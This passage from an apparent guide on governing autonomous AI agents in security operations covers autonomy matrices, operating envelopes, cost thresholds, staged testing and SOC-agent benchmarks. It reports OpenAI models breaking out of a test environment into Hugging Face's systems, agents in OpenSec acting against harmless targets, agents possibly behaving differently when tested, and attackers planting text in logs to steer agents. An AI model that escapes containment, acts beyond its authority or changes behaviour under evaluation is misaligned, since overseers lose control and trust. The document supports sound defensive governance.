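2. Estimate the blast radius (how many systems or people one mistake could affect) and how long a reversal would take. Under Zeltser's rule, the AI may act alone only if someone can undo a mistake before the damage spreads.
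3. Look for a gentler version of the action. If the agent moves suspected phishing into a recoverable quarantine, an administrator can restore a wrongly removed message, so the agent can handle routine cases alone.
4. Compare the cost of a wrongful action with the cost of waiting for a person. The formula for this comes later in the section.
5. Choose a level and name the person who answers for it. A new agent can start at Supervised and move up when its record supports the change.
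6. Build the limit into the agent's permissions. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software company Dariel, warns in IT-Online that an agent will probably obey a written instruction not to disable privileged accounts, but that a limit that really matters needs an approval step the agent cannot skip.

### Three rows of the matrix

Each row of the matrix covers a workflow where a mistake by the AI would be damaging or hard to reverse, even if people still approve every action. A row lists the autonomy levels, the accountable person and the gate, the point where somebody approves, overrides or rolls back an action. It also records the residual risk, the safeguard that limits it, the events that reopen the decision and the date the decision expires. The phishing row below builds on Zeltser's example, and the other details are invented.

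| Workflow | Autonomy | Accountable person | Gate | Residual risk | Reevaluation trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing phishing mail | Read: Independent. Quarantine: Conditional, up to 50 mailboxes per message. Delete: Supervised. | Head of email services | An analyst approves deletions and larger removals; an administrator can restore quarantined mail | A customer's order sits unread for hours; the quarantine keeps everything for 30 days | Agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter; new model version; expires after six months |
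| Isolating a staff laptop | Read device records: Independent. Isolate: Conditional, staff laptops only. | SOC manager | The analyst on duty can release a laptop at any time; servers and shared machines need approval | An employee loses an hour or two of work; the security console can still reach the laptop | Three wrongful isolations in a month; new model version; expires after six months |
| Revoking every credential in the company | Read login records: Independent. Revoke: Advisory. | Chief information security officer | The security chief and the head of identity systems must both agree; staff then carry out the revocation | An attacker keeps access while the two confer; the agent lists suspect accounts that staff can disable first | A drill in which agreement takes over 15 minutes; new identity provider; expires after three months |

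Teams are most likely to leave out the credential row, since the agent only gives advice there. But without it, an engineer who later connects the agent to the identity system may not know that anyone considered whether the agent should act alone. The row also shows that the word "reversible" can mislead. Revoking everyone's credentials is technically reversible, because staff can issue new passwords, but a company with 5,000 employees might need days to do it. The administrators doing the work would have lost their own access too, unless the company keeps a few emergency accounts outside the revocation.

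Zeltser treats a significant change to the model as grounds for reopening a decision, because the agent was given autonomy based on how the previous version performed. That trigger works only if the vendor has to announce such changes. A trigger based on a count needs adjusting as volumes change. Three wrongful isolations a month is an error rate of 30% for an agent that isolates ten laptops a month, and 0.3% for one that isolates a thousand. The expiry date catches changes that set off no trigger, such as a finance team gradually moving its month-end work onto laptops.

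### Choosing the accountable person

The security leader owns the matrix as a whole, like any other security policy, but each row has its own accountable person. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) calls for a human to be responsible for an AI system's actions, and for organisations to identify the leaders who approve and oversee AI-driven defence. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, also leaves accountability with the human defender. The organisation decides which person is accountable.

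The choice is difficult because each kind of mistake affects a different group. The SOC gets the blame for a missed attack, while the sales department loses revenue if an agent isolates the payment server. An owner affected by only one of these mistakes will probably set the level too high or too low. Slankamenac suggests that leadership decide which processes the organisation must keep running and which can tolerate immediate action, accepting that perhaps 1% or 2% of those actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse. Security specialists would then configure the tools to match. The head of payments should therefore agree to the row for a payment server, even if the security chief answers for it.

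The accountable person also needs the power to withdraw the agent's authority without asking for approval, and enough time to study its record. An analyst on the night shift usually has neither, so naming that analyst as the owner would only determine who is blamed when the agent makes a mistake.

### Declaring where an agent may act

A row in the matrix can state limits such as "staff laptops only", but real limits often depend on several conditions at once. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, a paper from October, borrow a solution from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which it may drive itself. Their Security Operational Design Domain has four dimensions: asset classes (A), time windows (T), levels of data sensitivity (D) and permitted responses (P). In their notation:

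ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

The right-hand side is the set of all combinations of one asset class, one time window, one sensitivity level and one response. The operating envelope is the subset that the organisation has authorised. Four asset classes, three time windows, three sensitivity levels and seven responses give 252 combinations, and permission for one does not extend to similar ones. For example, an agent that may isolate a laptop on an ordinary afternoon may not isolate it during a software roll-out without separate permission.

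The paper gives an example for a company's SOC:

| Dimension | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production devices; test identities | Production access roles; customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
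| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic down, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policy across several organisations' systems |

Two people must approve any isolation or revocation outside the asset limits. If information about planned changes is missing or stale, the agent may only give advice.

The hospital whose agent isolated a records server during a migration shows why the envelope needs more than one dimension. The envelope excludes migrations, but this works only if the agent can detect them. The hospital's change calendar was working but had no entry for the migration, so the agent could have classified the night as ordinary. The asset limit would still have stopped the agent, because a server that the wards depend on is a production system.

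Kang and colleagues let the envelope of permitted actions widen under stated conditions. For example, a severe ransomware indicator, combined with recent proof that the relevant systems are in their expected state, could temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production server. Without such exceptions, the agent could not act quickly in the emergencies where speed is most valuable. But a faulty sensor or an attacker can also produce a convincing ransomware indicator, so the evidence for an exception should come from a source other than the agent's own verdict.

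An agent under this framework is always in one of four control states:

- **Advisory (s0):** the agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible Automated (s1):** the agent acts alone if staff can undo the action within a set time, such as a quarantine of one machine that they can lift in minutes.
- **High-Impact Automated (s2):** the agent takes serious actions that people authorised in advance and must review afterwards, such as freezing the account that a critical application uses to log in.
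- **Halt (s3):** the agent stops and keeps only minimal authority.

Zeltser's Advisory and Supervised levels both fall under s0, since a person decides in each. The two schemes differ mainly in how quickly they change, since a row in the matrix may hold for months, while an alarm, a human override or a failed check on an update can change an agent's control state at once. A team could use both, with the matrix setting the highest state an agent may reach for each action and live conditions lowering it.

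Agents that can take more powerful actions must also meet stricter requirements. An agent that only advises needs ordinary AI governance. One that takes reversible actions needs a risk assessment, a way to override it, logs, rollback procedures and controlled updates. High-impact actions also require formal authorisation, independent validation, reporting to a registry and proof that someone can pay for any damage. Kang and colleagues stress that these tiers do not measure maturity, so an agent with an excellent record must still meet the strictest requirements if it may freeze critical accounts.

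The framework is untested in practice. Kang and colleagues applied it to two invented scenarios, and they present their cut-offs as defaults that each operator should adjust. The framework can help organise a decision, but there is no evidence yet that agents governed this way make fewer serious mistakes.

### Dividing duties among customer, vendor and provider

The same paper has a record for each organisation involved, listing its role, authority, duties and evidence. For the three most relevant here, it looks like this:

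| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer that deploys the agent, through its SOC supervisor | Demand a change of control state; halt the agent; suspend a tier of autonomy | Write and update the envelope; approve high-impact actions; rehearse override and rollback | Past versions of the envelope; approval logs; records of drills and halts |
| AI security vendor | Issue safety-critical updates; warn of drift; withdraw playbooks | Validate the envelope; disclose known limits; deliver updates on time | Model and policy versions; update records; reports from attack tests and audit-mode trials; component lists |
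| Managed service provider | Hold back actions that await approval; trigger a report to the registry | Monitor to the agreed standard; preserve records; cooperate with investigations | Escalation log; service reports; incident statements; records of evidence handed over |

Filling in such a table can reveal duties assigned without enough authority to carry them out. In this version, the provider must monitor the agent but has no power to halt it. If the provider's analyst sees the agent isolating healthy machines at 3 a.m., the analyst has to reach the customer before anyone can stop it. Most customers would benefit from giving the provider the power to halt the agent.

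If the customer has refused automatic updates from the vendor, the record should also state how quickly the customer will install safety updates itself. Otherwise the vendor can argue that its only duty was to deliver them on time.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Reversibility and blast radius describe the harm a wrongful action can do, but not the harm an attacker can do while the agent waits for a person. A simple calculation can weigh the two harms against each other.

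Let p be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack. Let C be the cost of acting on something harmless, and B the loss that the organisation avoids by acting at once against a real attack instead of waiting for a person. If the agent acts at once, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C. If it waits, the expected loss from the delay is p × B. Acting at once is cheaper when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

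which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The disruption from containing a real attack does not appear, because the organisation would suffer it either way, only slightly later if it waited. Estimating p takes testing, since an agent's own confidence score may be a poor guide to it. Some illustrative figures show how much the threshold can vary:

| Case | C | B | Act alone if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
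| Staff laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Payment server, slow approval | $500,000 | $2 million | 20% |
| Payment server, approval in five minutes | $500,000 | $100,000 | 83% |

For the laptop, 99 wrongful isolations would cost $19,800, slightly less than one correct isolation saves. The threshold applies to the least certain alert on which the agent should act. Many alerts above it may be far more certain, so the agent need not be wrong 99 times in 100, which staff would not tolerate. Slankamenac's limit of 1% or 2% applies to all automatic actions together, so an agent could use a 1% threshold and still stay within it.

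In the payment server example, the best choice depends on how quickly someone can approve the action. For an alert with a 50% chance of being real, acting at once has an expected cost of $250,000. Waiting for approval has an expected cost of $1 million if approval is slow, but $50,000 if it takes five minutes. Having a fast approver available therefore lowers the expected cost of the best choice by $200,000 on this one alert, which would pay for a good deal of on-call cover.

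Faster recovery lowers C instead. If the server's $500,000 comes from two hours of lost sales, a team that could restore it in 12 minutes would reduce C to $50,000. The threshold under slow approval would then drop from 20% to 2.4%.

The example envelope from Kang and colleagues mostly confines automatic containment to supervised hours, although under the formula autonomy seems most justified at night, when nobody is around and waiting costs most. Their caution makes sense because nobody is there to notice a wrongful isolation either, so C rises along with B. If the payment server stayed down until morning at a cost of $2 million, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%.

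### What the threshold leaves out

The calculation treats each alert separately, but an agent's mistakes often happen at the same time. A faulty update or a misread maintenance job can make hundreds of machines look infected in the same minute. At $200 each, 2,000 wrongful laptop isolations would cost $400,000. The true cost would be much higher, because the help desk could not release them all quickly and much of the company would stop working. A policy with a 1% threshold therefore also needs a cap on how many laptops the agent may isolate before it needs approval.

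Attackers can exploit a threshold too. An agent reads emails, logs and tickets, and Slankamenac points out that someone who can insert text into them may be able to push it towards a particular action. If wrongly isolating the payment server costs $500,000, a criminal who can fake the signs that trigger isolation can cause that damage with little effort, especially if the threshold is low.

The costs are guesses. If B for the payment server could be anywhere from $500,000 to $8 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% down to 6%. An organisation that cares only about average losses can still use the formula with average values of B and C. But a rare disaster can dominate the average, and few companies would be indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $100 million. One cautious approach is to calculate the threshold at both ends of the range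 and send an alert to a person if its probability falls between the two. Some harms cannot be priced at all, such as a hospital ward being unable to look up a patient's allergies.

There are usually more than two options. Suppose the agent could block only the payment server's connections to unfamiliar addresses. If this cost $20,000 when the alert was false and prevented $1.5 million of the $2 million loss when it was real, the threshold would be 1.3%, compared with doing nothing while waiting for a person. The agent could take this partial step on quite weak evidence and let a person decide whether to isolate the server fully. The formula also assumes that this person decides correctly, and waiting is worth much less if reviewers approve whatever appears on the screen.

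### What governments advise

Official advice puts more weight on C than on B. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The agencies' examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

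The agencies expect autonomy to grow in stages as evaluations support it. They are cautious partly because they doubt those evaluations. Agents may behave differently during testing, and existing methods only partly capture real working conditions. They say gaps in the methods make reliable validation nearly impossible. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency.

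This advice covers AI agents of every kind, including those that approve purchases or answer customers. Read literally, it would rule out most SOC agents, because one that searches mailboxes for phishing handles sensitive data and one that can isolate servers has power over critical systems. In the same month, the Australian Signals Directorate also published *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, written for security teams. It says AI can run several response playbooks at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, while people oversee high-impact decisions. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible.

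The same list recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and isolating a laptop changes its state. The two recommendations are compatible only if a person can approve a whole class of actions in advance. A row in Zeltser's matrix is one way to record such an approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed the subject again on 24 July, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It warned that agents may not behave as intended, but also called agentic AI a potential "powerful force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. It advised them to start with lower-risk uses and expand autonomy as assurance improves. The May guidance had also recommended starting small, though its tone was different.

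In NIST's voluntary draft profile, Megas and colleagues recommend that each organisation write rules for AI-enabled defence, including when people must review its output. They do not list actions that an agent may or may not take. The draft gives the highest of its three priority levels to writing those rules and naming responsible people. It also calls for confidence thresholds that indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on, and for a way to quickly disable a compromised agent's privileges. To contain AI-enabled attacks, it recommends automated measures such as blocking or isolating systems.

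NIST has not finished the document and is still reviewing comments, according to the document's web page. NIST has renamed it the *Cyber SI Profile* because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

### The case against waiting

Some practitioners think this caution now does more harm than good. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" because autonomous systems let defenders detect and fix threats at machine speed. The FBI's account of ARTEX and *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, both support the premise that attackers are getting faster.

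Slankamenac argues more narrowly that firewalls have long blocked traffic without human approval, and that a team gains little from automating a whole investigation if the response then waits for one person to approve it. He would rather people set policy and make the important decisions. He still wants some actions to require explicit approval and others to be off-limits to the agent.

Speed is also a reason for caution. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that both automated attacks and AI agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A SOC may therefore be unable to stop its own agent in time.

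The agencies and Slankamenac agree on the easy cases. Isolating one laptop can meet the Australian conditions, and Slankamenac gives it as an example of a suitable automatic action. He would also narrow an agent's authority over actions that have effects across the organisation or change who has access, including revoking every credential. They are more likely to disagree about systems like the payment server, where a wrongful action and a delay are both expensive.

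The Five Eyes guidance is weakest on these systems because it tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but not by the cost of delay. An organisation that followed it strictly would wait for approval before acting on the payment server, even when the delay could cost four times as much as a mistake. The speed of an attack is not enough to justify letting the agent act alone either, because it makes B large without showing how often the agent is right.

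The owner of a payment server can avoid some of this dispute through improvements that do not depend on the agent's accuracy. The harm from waiting is smaller if an on-call approver answers within five minutes, as is the harm from a mistake if staff have rehearsed restoring the server. If waiting still looks too harmful, the owner has a good reason to let the agent isolate the server without approval, provided tests on the organisation's own alerts show that p is above the threshold.

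## Testing a tool before it is allowed to act

An organisation can find out how often a tool is right by testing it in four stages: running it on old alerts, letting it judge live alerts without acting, letting it act with a person's approval, and letting it act alone within narrow limits. Later stages cost more, so a poor tool should fail early. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) propose a similar sequence for AI tools that search security logs, and they state the strongest claim each stage can support. For example, success on prepared test cases justifies a controlled trial but doesn't prove that the tool works in a live SOC. They have published the procedure but no results from a live SOC.

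### What each stage can show

A historical test replays alerts that the team has already closed and compares the tool's verdicts with the analysts'. It needs few resources, can be repeated for several tools, and doesn't cut off anyone's access. For the test to be fair, the team has to hide from the tool any information that was unknown when the alert arrived. A tool that can open the old ticket will find the analysts' verdict there. If it looks up an internet address in today's threat-intelligence feeds, it may find that investigators linked the address to a criminal group a week after the alert.

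The main weakness of a historical test is that the recorded answers may be wrong. If analysts once closed a real attack as harmless, a tool that recognises the attack is marked wrong. Analysts should therefore re-examine every case where they and the tool disagree. De La Cruz and colleagues also recommend comparing the tool with simpler methods on the same cases, including manual analysis and a library of fixed queries. An agent that does no better than a fixed rule adds risk without improving results.

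Audit mode, also called shadow mode, runs the tool on live data and records the actions it would have taken without carrying them out. The team learns how the tool handles late or missing logs and the organisation's unusual routines, such as a backup job that touches thousands of files every Sunday. Users won't report mistaken actions because none are carried out, so analysts have to investigate every proposed action themselves, preferably before they read the tool's explanation. Audit mode cannot show what an action would have broken, or how the tool would have handled an attacker who noticed the response and changed tactics. A one-month trial will also miss most of the year's unusual events, such as an annual software roll-out.

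In the third stage, the tool's actions take effect, but only after a person approves each one. The team can measure how much disruption a wrong isolation causes and how long a reversal takes, and use these measurements to replace some of the guesses in the cost threshold. The approval rate is weaker evidence of the tool's accuracy, because a 98% rate may mean that the tool is right 98% of the time or that analysts are approving proposals without checking them. A second reviewer should recheck a sample of the approved actions.

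Limited autonomous action might mean letting the tool isolate up to five laptops a day in one office, on weekdays, with an analyst reviewing each case the same afternoon. This is the first stage that shows what happens when the tool acts without anyone checking first. A good record there is only weak evidence of how the tool would perform on servers, or at a subsidiary with different software.

The accountable owner should set the pass mark for each stage before that stage begins, because a team that has spent six months on a trial will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. De La Cruz and colleagues add conditions that should prevent a tool from being promoted however accurate it is, including excessive privileges, missing audit logs and no means of rolling back. At every stage, the team should also test an agent on hostile text planted in the data it reads.

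### Why a low false-positive rate may not be low enough

Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a day, of which 20 come from real attacks. A tool with 95% recall catches 19 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also judges about 100 of the 99,980 harmless alerts to be hostile. Its precision is

19 / (19 + 100) ≈ 16%

so about five in six of its hostile verdicts are wrong.

At 99% precision, the tool could make one wrong hostile verdict for every 99 correct ones. With 19 correct verdicts a day, it could make 0.19 wrong ones a day, or about one every five days. Across 99,980 harmless alerts a day, that is a false-positive rate of about 2 in a million, or about 1/500 of the original 0.1%.

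| False-positive rate | Wrong hostile verdicts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 66% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 95% |
| 0.0002% (2 in a million) | 0.2 | 99% |

Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson formalised for attack detection more than two decades ago. Ndichu and colleagues still count it among the main causes of alert fatigue. The large SOC they cite has a true-attack rate of 0.01%, half the rate assumed in this example. At that rate, the tool's precision would fall to 9%.

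A test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases hides the problem. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model reports on how 1,000 programs, half of them malicious, behaved when run in isolation. It recognised 96.2% of the malicious programs and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones, so its precision was 92%. With the same error rates and 20 malicious programs in 100,000, its precision would be about 0.2%. Saul and colleagues concluded that the model alone produced too many false positives to be practical. Combining it with detection rules and a conventional classifier cut the false-positive rate to 0.03%, but with 20 malicious programs in 100,000, precision would still be only 39%.

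Practical tools avoid this problem by judging far fewer alerts. Suppose an earlier filter reduces the 100,000 alerts to 200, including 19 of the 20 attacks. If the tool kept its 95% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate on those 200, its precision would be 99%. It would probably do worse, because the harmless alerts that pass a good filter are the ones that look most like attacks. The team therefore has to measure the tool's error rate on the alerts that will reach it, rather than rely on a vendor's figure for ordinary traffic.

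### How many correct actions are enough

Precision is convenient to measure because analysts need to investigate only the alerts that the tool judged hostile. The number of alerts they need to check depends on the error rate they want to rule out. If 1% of a tool's actions are wrong, the chance of seeing no error in n independent actions is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A team that audits about 300 actions and finds no error can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the sample contains one error, it must include 473 actions to support the same claim.

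| Claim, at 95% confidence | Actions needed with no error | Actions needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

The team has to decide how many errors to allow before the test starts. If it plans for 300 actions, finds an error, and only then extends the test to 473, a tool with a 1% error rate has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. But a test that allows no errors fails many good tools. A tool that is wrong once in 200 actions, well within the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 actions without an error. A team that can run a longer test should plan to allow a few errors.

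These figures also hold only if each action is a separate trial. If a tool correctly isolates 300 laptops during one ransomware outbreak, it has repeated one judgement 300 times, so it is safer to count incidents than machines. The figures also depend on the reviewers judging correctly and the organisation not changing much during the test.

For many organisations the main obstacle is time. A company that isolates ten laptops a month would need two and a half years to collect 300 cases. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the underlying model several times, and the attacks or the network may have changed too. The company could instead settle for evidence that the error rate is below 5%, which requires 59 correct isolations in a row and takes about six months. This may well be enough for laptops that staff can release in minutes.

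### Actions too rare to test

Some actions are too rare to ever provide enough cases. If an agent would isolate a production server twice a month, collecting 300 cases would take more than 12 years. The calculation is pointless for an action such as revoking every credential in the company, which might come up once in several years.

Purple-team exercises can help test a tool before it is allowed to act. One group of the organisation's specialists imitates an attacker while another tries to detect and stop the attack, and the two share what they learn. Because the specialists know exactly what they did, the right verdict is not in dispute. They can add harmless decoys, such as an administrator copying a database during an announced migration, and check whether the tool wrongly acts on them. They can also measure how quickly an approver responds and check that a server works again after a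 rollback.

Exercises are also the most practical way to measure recall. In the SOC with 20 attacks a day, the tool misses one, leaving it among nearly 100,000 alerts judged harmless. If analysts recheck a random 1,000 of those each day, they have about a 1% chance of finding it. Planting 60 known attacks and counting how many the tool catches measures recall far better, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought to plant.

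Exercise results fall well short of statistical proof. Ten exercises without a mistake support only the claim that the error rate is below 26%, and that assumes real incidents resemble the exercises. An exercise can't show how often ordinary business activity looks like an attack, because the organisers choose the mix of ordinary and malicious activity. Agents may also behave differently during testing, as the Five Eyes agencies warn.

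Evidence from a common action can partly carry over to a rare one. The same model may judge laptops and servers, so a good record on laptops is some reason to trust it on servers. But administrators run scripts on servers that would look alarming on a salesperson's laptop. When an action is both rare and very disruptive, the evidence will usually justify only letting the agent recommend it or take a milder step. Letting the agent act alone would rest on a judgement about the harm delay could cause, and the owner should record that as the reason.

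### Why test data must be newer than training data

A tool in use always faces alerts from after its training, so a fair test must also use data from after the training period. Researchers often shuffled several years of malicious and harmless programs instead, trained a classifier on most of them and tested it on the rest. A classifier trained on a 2016 virus could then be scored on recognising a close relative from 2014.

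In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much shuffling the data inflated the results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both precision and recall are high. With shuffled data, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained both classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

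They also found that testing on an unrealistic share of malware could hide a classifier's poor performance on later apps. After training on data that was 90% malicious, DREBIN scored 0.94 on later apps when 90% of them were malicious, but 0.45 when only 10% were. A subtler fault arose when the harmless and malicious apps came from different years, because the classifier could tell them apart by age, for instance by detecting programming functions that did not exist when the malicious apps were written. A sound test therefore uses training data that predates the test data, takes harmless and malicious samples from the same period, and keeps the share of attacks realistic.

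Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time to compare classifiers that decay at different speeds. It is the average height of the curve formed by plotting a score such as F1 for each test period and joining the points with straight lines. If F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months, the average heights of the three segments are 0.85, 0.7 and 0.55, so the area under time is 0.70. A classifier that scored 0.70 every month would get the same result. The measure is useful for ranking designs, but a SOC also needs the monthly scores, because a tool that has dropped to 0.5 is a worse choice today than one holding at 0.70. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

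Arp and colleagues (2020) include this problem in a wider list of pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They use the term data snooping for training a model with information it would not have in practice. This can happen when developers ignore the order of events or let test cases influence the design. They also warn of spurious correlations, where a model learns a shortcut unrelated to security. For instance, if every attack in a SOC's test set came from one laboratory network, a tool could score perfectly by learning that network's addresses. They recommend techniques that identify the features behind a model's decisions, which could expose such a shortcut.

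Current work treats training on earlier data and testing on later data as standard. Ndichu and colleagues recommend this for tests of alert filters, for example training on the earliest 70% of the data and testing on the rest. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, set out a stricter procedure for ranking suspicious Windows files. They choose the decision threshold that catches 95% of the malware in data from before the test period, and don't adjust it once testing begins, because that would let them use the test data to improve the score. They have not yet published results.

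Language models make it harder to test a tool only on data newer than its training data. Saul and colleagues built their detector from files dated September 2019 and tested it on files from the following year. The F1 of a conventional classifier fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while their combined system stayed at 0.975. But Google trained Gemini 3 Pro years after those files appeared, so its training data may include public reports about the same malware, which could explain part of the combined system's steady score. A SOC that tests an agent on its own old incidents runs the same risk with any attack that made the news, so it should rely mainly on incidents from after the model's training data ends.

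### Microsoft's 99%

Few customers can collect 300 cases, but a large vendor can do so quickly. Microsoft's Defender security suite includes automatic attack disruption, which contains attacks without waiting for approval. Microsoft states that this feature keeps a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions. By confidence, Microsoft means its detectors' precision, which it measures on production data as a signal-to-noise ratio, in effect comparing correct detections with false ones. It tests each detector in audit mode before broad release, deploys it gradually, and lets customers undo every action.

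This is better evidence than a laboratory score because the data come from working companies, and Microsoft has far more cases than any one customer could gather. But Microsoft doesn't publish the number of cases, the period they cover or the margin of error. It also doesn't say whether each detector reaches 99% or only all the detectors combined.

Microsoft also judges the cases, sorting detections into true and false by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and classification led by its own experts. If a detector and the software that checks it rely on similar models, both may make the same mistake. Microsoft does not list customers' own verdicts among its methods. At the hospital whose administrator copied patient records during an unrecorded migration, the copying would still look like theft to an outside expert, so the wrongful isolation might count as a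 success unless the hospital reported the mistake.

Overall precision is also a poor guide to how a tool performs on a single network. Suppose a tool takes 20 automatic actions a year for each of 1,000 customers, and 200 of the 20,000 actions are wrong. Overall precision is 99%, even if all 200 mistakes fall on ten customers with unusual networks, for whom every action is wrong. A customer can't learn much from one year of its own results either. A tool with 99% precision has an 82% chance of getting all 20 actions right, but a tool with 90% precision still has a 12% chance.

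The figure also gives every mistake the same weight, so suspending an intern's account counts the same as cutting off a payment server. Microsoft describes evaluating each "detector hit". If the 99% is measured per hit, a single false hit that disables 30 accounts counts as one error. A detector that acts only on the most blatant cases can also easily keep 99% precision while failing to act on most intrusions.

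A customer can reasonably use the 99% as a starting estimate, then ask how many correct and wrong detections it is based on, broken down by type of action. Microsoft lets customers exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, but recommends against this because an excluded machine loses the protection. If wrongly isolating a server would cost $500,000, excluding it may be worth the risk until the customer has seen more evidence.

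### What benchmarks of SOC agents measure

Independent evidence from working SOCs is scarce. Only a small share of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues tested AI in production, and most relied on public datasets or simulations. Benchmarks, the main public alternative, let anyone run different models on the same tasks, but the tasks vary so much that "accuracy" means different things for different tasks.

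The simplest test is an exam. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, gives a model a report on a suspicious program or a document about an attacker, followed by multiple-choice questions. Several answers may be right, and the model scores only if it picks all of them and no others. Models in the 2025 paper answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly, and 43–53% of the threat-intelligence questions when they read the documents as images. Specialised training does not guarantee a better score. A newer cybersecurity model described in *CT0* (2026) scored 17.2–25.7% on 478 of the 609 malware questions, depending on how its developers set it up.

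Other benchmarks make the model search for evidence. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks in a fictional company's Microsoft cloud system and collected 57 tables of logs. Each of the 589 test questions gives the agent context from one alert and asks for a detail linked to another, which the agent has to find by querying the logs. An agent that fails can still earn partial credit for the steps it uncovered, with 0.4 for the last step before the answer and less for earlier ones. Microsoft (2025) reported a score of 56.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and a later version of the paper reports a best score of 60.6%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 29.3%, so progress has been fast.

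Test results depend heavily on how much help the agent gets. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models between 75,000 and 135,000 raw Windows log records, with no alert to start from, and asked for the exact time of every malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of them on average. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, November 2026) gave agents an alert, a set of investigation tools and a simulated company with at least 600,000 logged events. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 82–88% of the addresses, domains and other traces the attackers left. The models in *LEGION* were newer, but much of the difference probably comes from the easier starting point.

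For automatic response, the precision figures in *LEGION* matter more. Only 61–72% of the traces that the GPT-5.5 agents reported were genuine, so a playbook that blocked every address on their lists would block many harmless ones. With four other models, precision ranged from 40% to 85%, and the most precise setup reached only 37% of the conclusions a competent investigator should draw. The agents did worst on slow invoice fraud and on employees stealing data with their own passwords, where no single event looks malicious. They still beat a fixed sequence of queries written by experts, which supports using agents for investigation.

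*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) is unusual because it scores what agents do instead of what they report. Four models each handled 40 simulated intrusions and could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. When they acted, they always identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of its cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most restrained, did so in 45%. At best, barely half of the containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. These models are about a year old and newer ones may be more restrained, but the result shows why a team can't assume that an agent will act safely because its verdicts are good.

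Good results on one network may not carry over to another. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the same reconstructed attacks with different sets of logs. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that could be proved from the logs, and cited enough of it in their reports for 25%. When only the logs from individual machines were kept and the network logs were removed, the share of actions with proper citations fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But the models no longer documented 35.5% of the actions they had documented with full logs, although the remaining logs still contained the proof. The average hardly changed because they documented other actions instead. A company that switches off a log source to save money should therefore rerun its tests, even if the average score hardly changes.

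Every case in *LEGION* and *OpenSec* contains a real attack, which limits their use for deciding how much autonomy to give an agent. They can show whether an agent picks the right targets during an intrusion, but not how often it would isolate a machine in response to a false alarm, and nearly all alerts in a real SOC are false alarms.

### Comparing benchmarks with vendors' claims

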